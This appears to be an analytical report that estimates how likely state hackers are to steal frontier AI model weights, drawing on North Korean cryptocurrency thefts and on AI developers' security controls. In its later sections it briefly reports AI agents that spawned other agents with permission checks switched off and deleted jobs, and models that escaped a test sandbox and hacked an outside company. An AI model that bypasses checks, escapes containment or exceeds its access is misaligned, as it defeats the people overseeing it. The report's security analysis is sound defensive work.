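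Sabotage gives a state more reason to break into an AI developer than to steal from it. A rival government might want to delete a model, delay its training or secretly change how it behaves. Conant and Tilley mention model manipulation as one danger of North Korean workers at AI companies. A saboteur must be able to change files but doesn't need to copy a terabyte out, so sabotage campaigns shouldn't count toward the attempt rate for theft. They could still raise the risk of theft, because hackers who get in to damage a model may decide to copy it as well.

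### A range of attempt rates

The number of serious campaigns against a large exchange is unknown, because Binance's count of blocked threats doesn't separate campaigns from minor attempts. Assume that a large exchange faces one serious campaign a year and that there are five frontier AI developers. If China ran 100 operations a year and used 5 per cent of them to try to steal weights, each developer would also face one a year, and the relative attempt rate would be 1.

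The assumption about exchanges matters as much as the one about China. If a large exchange actually faces four serious campaigns a year, every relative rate in the table falls to a quarter of its listed value. The third column gives the yearly chance that a state gains access to the weights, assuming each campaign is as likely to succeed as one against an exchange. It doesn't account for the difficulty of getting the file out, or for differences in the attacker's skill and the developer's defences.

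| Estimate | Attempt rate relative to a large exchange | Yearly risk of access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.3% | North Korea keeps to coins. China gets most of what it wants from open-weight models, resold access and distillation, so the five developers together face one campaign every two years. |
| Middle | 1 | 3.4% | China wants secret and lasting use of the best models, but cheaper routes meet most of its needs. It runs about five campaigns a year against the five developers. |
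| High | 3 | 10% | Developers close the routes to distillation or hold back their most capable models. China runs about ten campaigns a year, and other states together run five. |

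## Adjusting for the attacker: whether North Korea sets a minimum for other states

*How North Korea built the world's best army of hackers* (Yeung, 2026) describes North Korea as both one of the poorest countries on Earth and the world's most formidable hacking force. These descriptions suggest an argument that North Korea's record sets a minimum for richer states: if a poor and isolated country can rob Binance, a rich state with many more engineers can do at least as well against an AI developer.

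The argument is that other states are at least as skilled as North Korea, would put in as much effort, and would accept the same consequences if caught. If all three claims were true, the yearly risk of 3.4 per cent at the largest exchanges would be a minimum for any similarly defended firm that a richer state might want to rob.

### How a poor country trains good hackers

A country's wealth is a poor guide to its skill at one particular thing. Kenya is much poorer than Germany but has far better marathon runners. North Korea puts an unusual share of its talent into hacking. *Kim Jong Un's secret cyber army*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the authorities pick 150 to 200 children a year, some as young as 11, to study computer science. The best go to top universities at 17, and a few of those become hackers, whose training includes cryptocurrency protocols. South Korea's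 spy agency estimated in 2024 that North Korea's cyber operations employed about 8,400 people. Slashdot's *How North Korea Built the World's Best Army of Hackers* (2026), which quotes Yeung's article at length, reports that some elite students have also trained in China or Russia.

Much of this comes from defectors, and some of it may be out of date. Kim Heung-kwang, who trained hackers for the state, fled in 2004, more than a decade before North Korea formed its specialised cryptocurrency team in 2016 or 2017, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Kim's account is probably more reliable on how the state selects children than on what it pays successful hackers now.

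Hacking is also cheap compared with most of what a state does. RAND puts the cost of a standard operation by a leading state at up to $10 million, so the Bybit theft alone could have paid for about 146 operations at that price. North Korea is poor but funds its hacking programme well, while many richer countries have no comparable programme. The claim about skill can therefore apply only to particular richer states, and China and Russia are the obvious candidates.

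### Whether China and Russia are at least as skilled

The MSMT says North Korea's hackers are "approaching" China's and Russia's in sophistication, which implies they are still somewhat behind. It attributes this judgement to its member governments and gives no measure to support it. But there is also a public record of Chinese and Russian attacks on technology firms, much of it in accounts by Google, Microsoft and the US government.

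| Operation | Blamed on | What the hackers got |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Hackers in China | Intellectual property; at least 20 other large companies were also targets |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | An infected update that up to 18,000 customers downloaded, and access to about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Hackers linked to the Chinese state | A signing key, and with it the email of 22 organisations |
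| Microsoft, 2023 to 2024 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Senior executives' email and some source code |

The Chinese operation against Microsoft in 2023 most resembles a cryptocurrency theft. The hackers obtained a key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired, and used it to forge logins. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board published its investigation in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how they had got it. At Bybit, Bitget and Binance, the North Korean hackers didn't need to take a key. The Russian hackers got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity, a basic weakness much like those that let hackers into Binance. These cases show that China and Russia can break into very large technology firms, but not how often they fail.

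The main objection to treating North Korea's record as a minimum for other states is that North Korea may be better than anyone else at stealing cryptocurrency. Its hackers have practised for about a decade. They also learn within minutes whether a method worked and how much it earned, whereas a spy may wait years to find out whether a stolen document mattered. In AsiaOne's *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026), Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX describes TraderTraitor as the most capable of North Korea's financially focused groups, with some of the country's most experienced operators. In the same article, Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos credits the hackers with great skill at learning which people and programs inside a firm must authorise a payment. If the hackers are that unusual, their record could be close to a maximum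 for other states.

Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs told CNN that the North Koreans are "kind of in a league of their own" because no other state uses a spy unit purely to steal money. That is a difference in what states choose to do rather than what they are able to do. North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency losses, nearly 89 per cent in 2026, also partly reflects that choice. The share is good evidence that North Korea outperforms criminals, who also want the money and get the same quick feedback, but it is hardly any evidence about China, which isn't known to have tried a theft on that scale.

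North Korea's special expertise is also mostly in steps that someone stealing model weights can skip, such as understanding a signing service and laundering coins. Copying a very large file out unnoticed matters more, and spies have more practice at that. In 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders, apparently from China, had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter jet. None of North Korea's large cryptocurrency thefts required moving nearly as much data.

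Fake recruitment may be an exception, since it would work on AI engineers and North Korea has had more practice at it than almost anyone. But China can presumably make up for this, for example by recruiting real employees. China and Russia are probably at least as good as North Korea at gaining access to a technology firm, and better at getting a large file out.

### Whether they would try as hard

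A state's effort includes how many campaigns it runs and how long it continues a campaign after a setback. An estimate should separate the two, because the attempt rate already includes the number of campaigns.

Carlsen estimates that North Korean hackers attempt tens or even hundreds of thousands of thefts a year. Many of these attempts aim for a few hundred dollars from one person, so we can learn little from the figure about serious campaigns against large firms. The Binance campaign is more informative because the hackers kept trying for five months and came back through another employee after losing their access.

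That kind of persistence makes success more likely. In the earlier made-up example of a four-step theft, three tries at the first step instead of one raised the hackers' chance of success from about 6 to 11 per cent. A state whose hackers were equally skilled but gave up after one failed approach would therefore succeed little more than half as often.

Other states do sometimes persist. Microsoft discovered the Russian intrusion in January 2024 and announced it a week later. It then reported that some of the hackers' attacks, such as mass password guessing, had increased as much as tenfold in February. But one campaign against one of the world's largest software companies doesn't show that Russia or China would be as determined against every AI developer.

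North Korea has an unusually strong reason to persist, because hacking brings in about half of its foreign currency. One of the MSMT's member governments thinks Kim Jong Un probably communicates directly with the hacking units about important operations. Chinese and Russian services have many other governments, armies and companies to spy on, and their budgets don't depend on theft. An estimator shouldn't assume these services would spend five months on each AI developer without some other reason to think weights are a top priority.

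### What each state has to lose

North Korea loses very little when the FBI blames it for another theft. It has no diplomatic relations with the United States, Japan or South Korea, and is already under heavy sanctions. The MSMT calls it "an aggressive and highly risk-acceptant threat actor", mainly because Kim relies so much on hacking to reach his goals.

North Korea does have some ties to protect. China accounts for well over 90 per cent of its recorded trade. The MSMT found that North Korean launderers had used at least fifteen Chinese banks, and that between 1,000 and 1,500 North Korean IT workers were in China. North Korea has also sent troops and munitions to Russia. But neither partner is likely to punish it severely for robbing a cryptocurrency exchange. Even close ties don't always prevent hacking. One North Korean group has spied on Russian officials since at least 2012.

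China has far more to lose from retaliation than North Korea does. It traded hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods with the United States in 2025, and its companies depend on foreign customers and suppliers. If Chinese hackers visibly did as much damage to an American company as the Binance theft did, Washington could respond with sanctions or tighter limits on trade.

Past penalties for spying, however, have been mild. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who still travelled to Beijing for trade talks the month after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion. After the SolarWinds operation, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, including on six technology companies, but Russia's foreign intelligence service later broke into Microsoft. A government might respond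 more harshly to the theft of a frontier model than to the theft of email, particularly if it considered the model dangerous, but no public case shows whether it would.

Fear of getting caught can also change how a state carries out a theft. The Binance hackers no longer needed to stay hidden once the coins had moved. A Chinese team that wanted to stay hidden might copy the weights more slowly or give up when it saw signs of an investigation. Such caution could make a single campaign less likely to succeed, even if the team were more skilled than North Korea's.

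The claim about consequences is therefore false for China, though its ties are a weaker deterrent than they may seem. Russia is between North Korea and China, since Western sanctions have already cut much of the trade it could lose.

### Attackers' use of AI in 2026

The record of thefts covers 2022 to 2026, and attackers may have improved during that time. AI could raise North Korea's chance of success or give less experienced hackers some of its skill.

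Microsoft's assessment of attackers' use of AI changed quickly during 2026. In March, its *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described their use of AI agents as early experimentation, not yet seen at scale and limited by poor reliability. On a Microsoft podcast (2026) that month, the analyst Greg Schlomer suggested that bureaucratic groups such as Jade Sleet, the company's name for TraderTraitor, probably lacked the flexibility to start using AI immediately. By the end of October, Microsoft had placed TraderTraitor at the top of a four-stage scale of AI adoption, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026).

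One reason for the high ranking was a burst of fake recruiting in June. Within a week, TraderTraitor posed as three companies, each with its own web domains and social media profiles. The people it approached included AI specialists. Another North Korean group produced over 100 deceptive PDFs in August and September, sometimes dozens within minutes. Google also reported that suspected North Korean hackers had exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*).

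Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs thought the Drift and KelpDAO thieves had apparently used AI to choose targets and design their attacks.

Most of this evidence is indirect. Analysts saw hackers working faster or more precisely and inferred that AI was the reason. A simple script that fills in names can also produce dozens of PDFs in minutes, although Microsoft considers AI the highly likely explanation. The Drift theft involved months of meetings with hired intermediaries, which AI can't explain. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the Binance theft. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) also treats the use of AI as experts' opinion, despite its headline. Microsoft says that people still direct North Korea's operations.

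The evidence is firmer for ARTEX, a free program that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. It uses AI agents to plan an attack, choose tools and carry out the steps. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used it to search GitHub for secrets that control other organisations' applications. Agents then used those applications to act inside the organisations. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen four Chinese and two North Korean groups using ARTEX. The six do not include TraderTraitor. In some cases they gained privileged access within minutes, but ARTEX adds no new attack techniques.

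Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including large technology companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the group got into only a few of its targets.

Roberts describes the Binance theft as part of a wave of hacking that security experts call "Black October". A wave of attacks mostly raises the attempt rate. How much AI raises the success probability depends on which step it helps with. In the four-step example, giving the hackers unlimited tries at the first step would raise their overall chance of success only from 11 to 12.5 per cent, because they would still get one try at each of the other three. If AI instead raised their chance at each of those later steps from 50 to 60 per cent, their overall chance would rise to about 19 per cent. The evidence on TraderTraitor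 is mostly about approaching victims, but ARTEX could help with the later steps too.

### A floor on success, given equal effort

Only the argument's claim about skill holds up, and only for a few states with strong hacking programmes. If China or Russia put as much effort into a campaign as North Korea does, and faced the same defences, its chance of gaining access would probably be at least as high. The claims about effort and consequences are too weak to set a minimum for how often a state tries, or for the yearly risk.

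An estimate accounts for the attacker's skill by multiplying the success probability by a factor. This multiplier is 1 for North Korea and should usually be 1 or more for China or Russia. The table shows the effect of a multiplier of 2 at each of the three attempt rates from the previous section.

| Attempt rate relative to a large exchange | Yearly risk of access, same success probability as North Korea | Yearly risk of access, twice the success probability |
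|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 19% |

The multiplier of 2 is only an illustration, because there is no public count of failed Chinese or Russian campaigns to calculate it from. Estimates should also allow some chance that the multiplier is below 1, because North Korea's practice may matter more than it seems to, or fear of detection may make other states give up sooner.

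The starting rate needs a separate adjustment for AI only if it doesn't already include AI's effect. The rate for 2025 and 2026 alone is 8.4 per cent, and better tools may be one reason it is higher than the five-year figure. Adding a large increase for AI to that 8.4 per cent could count the same improvement twice.

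## Adjusting for the defender: custodians and AI developers compared

Every yearly risk estimate so far assumes that an AI developer guards its weights about as well as a large exchange guards its coins. If the developer's security is better or worse, the success probability needs another multiplier, like the one for the attacker's skill.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, says that the *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify the report. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop most criminals but not a capable state. Nobody seems to have published a RAND level for Bybit or Binance, so an estimator has to compare custodians and AI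 developers one security control at a time.

### The reported levels

Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the *Financial Times* that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Faisal reports that Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint, but the true level could be lower as well as higher, because outsiders can miss a company's lapses just as easily as its secret defences.

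Anthropic's own documents also suggest a level of roughly "just below level 3". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it aims to protect the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers and against unsophisticated insiders. It leaves out "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with real access.

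Anthropic also leaves out state programmes that target the company. It therefore doesn't claim that its protections would stop a campaign like the one against Binance. It repeated the exclusion in August and added that no frontier developer could yet withstand such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report. Anthropic knows its own security better than its rivals', so the admission is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

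Other developers have also published commitments. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes several controls, including multi-person approval for access to stored research weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends higher RAND security levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. These documents describe what the companies intend to do but don't show how well they do it.

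### Rules for custodians

Custodians have more outside rules to follow than AI developers do. Since 2020 Japan has required exchanges to keep at least 95 per cent of customers' cryptocurrency in cold wallets. Hong Kong requires 98 per cent, plus insurance or other funds to cover all losses from hot wallets and half of those from cold ones. New York's cybersecurity regulation, which covers licensed cryptocurrency firms, requires a yearly penetration test, in which experts try to break into a firm's systems. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a custodian is liable for coins lost through its own failings, up to their market value. The voluntary CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS) also sets three levels of security for how firms create, store and use keys.

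Not all of these rules applied to the robbed firms, but Japan's applied to DMM Bitcoin, which still lost $308 million. According to the FBI, the hackers deceived an employee of Ginco, a wallet software company, and then probably altered a genuine transfer request from DMM Bitcoin. Bybit's cold wallet was a program on a blockchain, and after the Bybit theft, Hong Kong's regulator told exchanges not to build cold wallets that way.

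| Control | Rules and standards for custodians | At the robbed firms | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the asset sits | Nearly all coins in cold wallets | Binance lost under 4% of its holdings, all from hot wallets; Bybit lost a cold wallet | Complete copies on many servers, often at several cloud companies |
| Hardware protection | Keys kept in tamper-resistant devices | Bybit's signers had hardware wallets, but the thieves didn't need the keys | Hardware keys for staff logins; weights are too large for a key-storage device |
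| Approval by several people | Wallets that need several keys, at the CCSS's higher levels | Three people at Bybit; at Binance, one engineer's token was enough to deploy software | Anthropic and OpenAI require more than one person to approve access to weights |
| Isolation of developers' machines | Keys used only in trusted environments | Hackers controlled engineers' laptops at Safe and Binance | Anthropic allows only approved software on staff devices |
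| Supplier access | A written policy on suppliers' security, in New York | Thieves came through suppliers at Bybit, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin | Cloud companies host weights; data vendors' staff can use some models |
| Vetting of staff | Background checks on people who handle keys | The deceived engineers were genuine employees | Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of authorised users, in New York | Ronin took six days to notice its loss; Binance missed intruders for at least four weeks | Central logs with automatic alerts at Anthropic, but gaps in its monitoring of AI agents |
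| Outside audit | Yearly penetration tests, in New York | Binance had a certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard | Anthropic tries to align with ISO 27001 and has outsiders review its risk reports |
| Who bears the loss | The custodian, up to market value, in the EU | Bybit and Binance covered customers' losses | The developer loses its lead; victims of misuse bear other harm |

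A control's presence in the table doesn't mean that it worked, as Bybit's three approvals show.

### The Binance campaign against Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls on access to weights. Comparing them with the steps of the Binance theft is a better way to judge their value than counting them.

Anthropic's rule that only approved software can run on staff devices might have blocked the malware in the fake coding test. But an approved tool can often run an unapproved script, so the rule probably makes this step harder but not impossible.

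Once the hackers controlled an engineer's computer, several of Anthropic's other controls would have done little to stop them. Hardware login keys, a list of approved devices and restrictions on network location all help against a thief who uses stolen credentials from another machine, but the Binance hackers worked from the engineers' own machines. Anthropic also makes people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. This would have hindered the hackers at Safe, who relied on stolen session tokens, but a patient intruder can wait for the engineer to log in again.

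Requiring a second person's approval is probably Anthropic's biggest improvement over Binance. The hackers would have had to deceive or compromise a second employee to reach the weights. They might have managed this, since they controlled three engineers' computers at Binance, and at Ronin and Bybit a single compromise defeated several approvals. An estimator should find out whether the two people use separate devices and whether they see the request through the same internal tool.

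A thief may be able to get around that approval by using an automated account. Servers have to load the weights whenever they start a model, and nobody can approve every load by hand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive, begun in April, that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Because standing access is lasting permission, a thief who took over one of the remaining accounts might not need anyone's approval.

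During the same drive, Anthropic started requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. A strict check of this kind on requests to Binance's signing service might have stopped the theft at its last step. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It says it made these changes because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, which suggests that the work was both serious and overdue.

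### Why weights may be harder to guard

An exchange can keep 95 per cent of its coins offline and still serve its customers, but a developer can't do the same with the weights of a model it sells, because they have to be on running servers. The nearest equivalent to a cold wallet would be a network with no outside connection, where researchers could train and study a model. In its goals for May 2026, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

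The number of copies matters too. When thieves empty one hot wallet, the rest of the exchange's coins are safe, but thieves who steal any one copy of the weights have the whole model. If a developer keeps copies at ten sites, each with an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, the chance that the model is stolen in a given year is about 9.6 per cent. Improving security at nine of the sites cannot bring that below the 1 per cent risk at the tenth. In 2024 RAND recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems, which conflicts with serving customers from many data centres.

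Anthropic's commercial models run on its own services and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic's safety policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and such a team could work at a cloud company, so the post concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied to the post.

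Whether or not Anthropic broke its promise, the argument about hosts is mostly right. A cloud employee who can read a server's memory may be able to read the weights on it. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it, can reduce that risk. RAND recommended it for weights. Cloud companies have a strong commercial reason not to spy on their customers, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of their employees. Each additional host gives it more people to approach.

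Researchers add to the exposure because, besides running models, they need to retrain them, compare versions and study their internal workings. Allowing this work only through restricted tools would be safer but would hinder some experiments. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises Rosen's view that better security would require isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow development, and a developer racing its rivals may be unwilling to accept the delay.

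Developers also bear less of the potential harm than exchanges do. A robbed exchange owes its customers a known sum, but if someone used stolen weights to attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks that AI companies describe and what they spend on security. She thinks governments should require the companies to do more. Liability isn't enough by itself, however, since Bybit and Binance were robbed despite having strong financial reasons to prevent it.

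### Why weights may be easier to guard

An exchange sends coins to strangers all day, and a theft can look like a withdrawal, so the exchange has to pick out thefts from millions of legitimate transfers. An AI developer never needs to send its weights to a customer, so it can forbid all transfers of weights except those between a short list of its own sites, and investigate any other transfer. Anthropic has technical controls meant to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, and since the April drive its computing clusters have blocked all outbound traffic by default.

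This advantage is separate from the file's size, which the estimate already accounts for. Lowering the success probability because the file is large would count its size twice.

Backing from large cloud companies also helps. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can afford guards, specialised hardware and large security teams, and a start-up that rents their computers benefits from all three. But a good host can't protect a customer when hackers use a valid login, which is how they got into Safe's account at Amazon. And the Chinese and Russian break-ins at Microsoft show that a large host isn't necessarily safe.

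### Break-ins at AI developers

Several people have got into AI developers' systems without reaching model weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The work was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Such programmes help a company find its weaknesses early, so the break-in isn't purely bad news about OpenAI. But the attackers were a team of three, closer to RAND's second category of attacker than to a state.

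A month later researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations with its models. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

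Business systems can be much less secure than the servers that hold weights, so the Cathedral intrusion provides little direct evidence about RAND levels. It matters more as a possible first step toward stealing weights, because internal messages can reveal who works on which systems. Similar information helped the Binance hackers after they lost their access in June.

Another intrusion at Anthropic came through its vendors. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could reach Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights. The account resembles that of the Discord group that used Mythos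 in the same month, so an estimator should check whether they describe the same intrusion before counting both.

A case with no intruder may be more worrying. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's monitoring of AI use didn't cover the employee or the agents, and the company found out only because one agent deleted many other jobs. A thief using an agent to copy files would not have deleted any jobs, so the theft would not have been discovered that way, though network monitoring might still have caught a large transfer. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. By the end of August, it had also extended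 monitoring to most other internal use of its best models as agents.

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment while trying to pass an evaluation. An intruder who gains control of such a model inside the company might use it to get past other internal barriers.

None of these people or agents is known to have reached weights, but this is weak evidence that the weights are well protected. The contractors wanted to use the models. Hacktron and Cathedral were doing security research and may never have tried to copy weights. Binance could have cited a similar record in the summer of 2026, after it found an intruder and lost no coins.

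### Discounting a reported level

A company's description of its own security is less reliable when it is flattering. Anthropic's admission that it can't withstand a determined state can be taken at or near face value, because the company has no obvious reason to make itself look weaker than it is. Its list of ten controls warrants more skepticism. According to the same commentary, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten in August and redacted them, without identifying which six. A redacted caveat might be minor, or it might describe the route a thief would take.

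The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details, partly because a full account of the gaps in security would help attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so a state that placed an employee at the company could read about defences that outside estimators can't assess.

One way to apply the discount is to assign a probability to each level the developer might really be at, then use those probabilities to average the chances of success. Suppose a serious state campaign succeeds 40 per cent of the time against SL2, 20 per cent against SL3 and 5 per cent against SL4. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If a developer reports SL3 but has a 40 per cent chance of really being at SL2, the campaign's chance of success is 28 per cent instead of 20. If a developer reports SL4 but has a 30 per cent chance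 of really being at SL3 and a 10 per cent chance of being at SL2, the campaign's chance is 13 per cent instead of 5.

Doubt about the reported level therefore raises the estimated risk by a factor of 1.4 for the developer that reports SL3 and 2.6 for the one that reports SL4. A high reported level needs better proof than a modest one because wrongly accepting it causes a larger error in the estimate.

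The discount should be smaller if outsiders tested the defences with full access and could publish what they found. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of its risk reports, but reviewing a report doesn't test whether an attacker could reach the weights. The discount should grow as an assessment gets older, because the security level it found may not apply to data centres that opened after it was made. In August Anthropic warned that its attack surface was expanding as it added computing capacity from providers whose security varied in quality.

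### When to depart from the exchanges' success probability

A multiplier of 1 is a reasonable starting point for OpenAI and Anthropic. Two-person approval and the absence of legitimate outside transfers are reasons to lower it, while the number of copies and the lack of cold storage are reasons to raise it. The reported security levels don't show which way to adjust, because large exchanges might also be around SL3.

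The table assumes one serious campaign a year by hackers as skilled as North Korea's. As before, the yearly risk is the risk of access to the weights, not of a completed theft.

| Multiplier | Evidence that would justify it | Yearly risk of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Few copies, all on closely controlled systems; almost no accounts with standing access; approvals on separate devices; outside testers who start from an engineer's laptop repeatedly fail to reach weights | 1.7% |
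| 1 | Published controls that look good on paper, with undisclosed exceptions and little outside testing | 3.4% |
| 2 | One person's credentials are enough to reach weights; sensitive clusters without monitoring; a past intruder who reached systems that hold weights | 7% |

Each failed test attack should move the estimate only a little. Suppose 2 per cent of realistic test campaigns would succeed against a well-defended developer and 20 per cent against a badly defended one. One failed campaign then favours good defences by a factor of only about 1.2 (98 per cent divided by 80), whereas one successful campaign favours bad defences by a factor of ten. Even five independent failures favour good defences by a factor of less than three. A developer's announcement that it has passed a single test therefore gives an estimator very little reason to choose 0.5.

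The defender and attacker multipliers can also overlap. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a developer can stop, so "below SL4" partly describes how capable leading states are. An estimator who has already doubled the success probability because China is more skilled than North Korea shouldn't double it again just because a developer can't withstand China. The second doubling would be justified only if the developer's defences were also worse than those of the robbed exchanges.

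## Combining the evidence into an estimate of weight theft

The yearly risk of 3.4 per cent at the largest exchanges is based on three thefts, and adjusting the figure adds no new cases. Three other sources of evidence are state intrusions into large technology firms, the record of AI developers, and published forecasts of weight theft. The table compares each source with the case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

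| Source | Asset | Attacker | Defender | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency thefts | Different: one approval can move the coins | One state that needs money | Similar: rich firms that guard digital assets | Good for large thefts, very poor for failed attempts |
| State intrusions into technology firms | Fairly similar: source code, keys and email | The likeliest thieves of weights | Very similar; some of these firms host weights | Poor |
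| AI developers' own record | The same | Anyone who has tried | The same | Poor, and only a few years long |
| Forecasts | The same | Often includes criminals | The same | Opinions, not a count |

Unfortunately, the two records that best match the case are also the ones most likely to be missing thefts.

### State intrusions into technology firms

The Chinese and Russian operations described earlier took intellectual property from Google in 2009 and a signing key, email and source code from Microsoft in two intrusions that began in 2023. The hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds attack also got into Microsoft, which said in 2021 that they had downloaded some source code for Azure, Intune and Exchange.

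The reference class is Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft from 2009 to 2026. These firms had four thefts of something closely guarded in 90 firm-years. The method used for the exchanges gives a yearly probability of 4.9 per cent per firm, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 to 9.0 per cent.

This figure is less reliable than it looks. Three of the four thefts were from Microsoft, a rate of one every six years, while the other four firms together had one in 72 firm-years. Microsoft may be a more attractive target, easier to steal from, or more willing to disclose thefts. The four cases are also well known, and a more thorough search would probably find others.

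Many thefts must be missing from the public record. Google chose to announce the 2009 intrusion, but most of the 20 or more other companies that the hackers targeted never did. Microsoft learned of the Chinese intrusion only because a customer, the US State Department, noticed something odd in its logs. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year, but we can't work out the number of thefts from that figure.

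On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX, a free AI hacking program, to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to *The Jerusalem Post*. If the report is right, Chinese hackers can get into agencies that specialise in keeping secrets, which makes it harder to believe that an AI company could keep them out.

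### AI developers' own record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No government or developer seems to have confirmed one since.

A count of weight thefts should exclude distillation and thefts of other data, though some headlines suggest that weights were stolen. Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, is about distillation. According to *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), hackers auctioned private data stolen from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic.

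An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models for people to download, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people put the chance of confirmation before 2027 that OpenAI weights got out during the incident at 7 per cent (*Will it be confirmed before 2027…*). Even if the weights did get out, no state stole them, so an estimator should keep a separate list for weights that leave without a human thief.

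A record with no thefts sets a limit on the risk. For example, five developers over four years make 20 developer-years. If each developer's yearly chance of theft is p, the chance of no theft in that period is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5 per cent when p is 13.9 per cent. The "rule of three", which divides three by the number of developer-years without a theft, gives a similar answer of 15 per cent. A yearly risk much above 15 per cent would therefore be hard to reconcile with the record.

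That figure is an upper limit and would be a poor best guess. A yearly risk of 1 per cent fits the record far better, because it gives an 82 per cent chance of no thefts in 20 developer-years.

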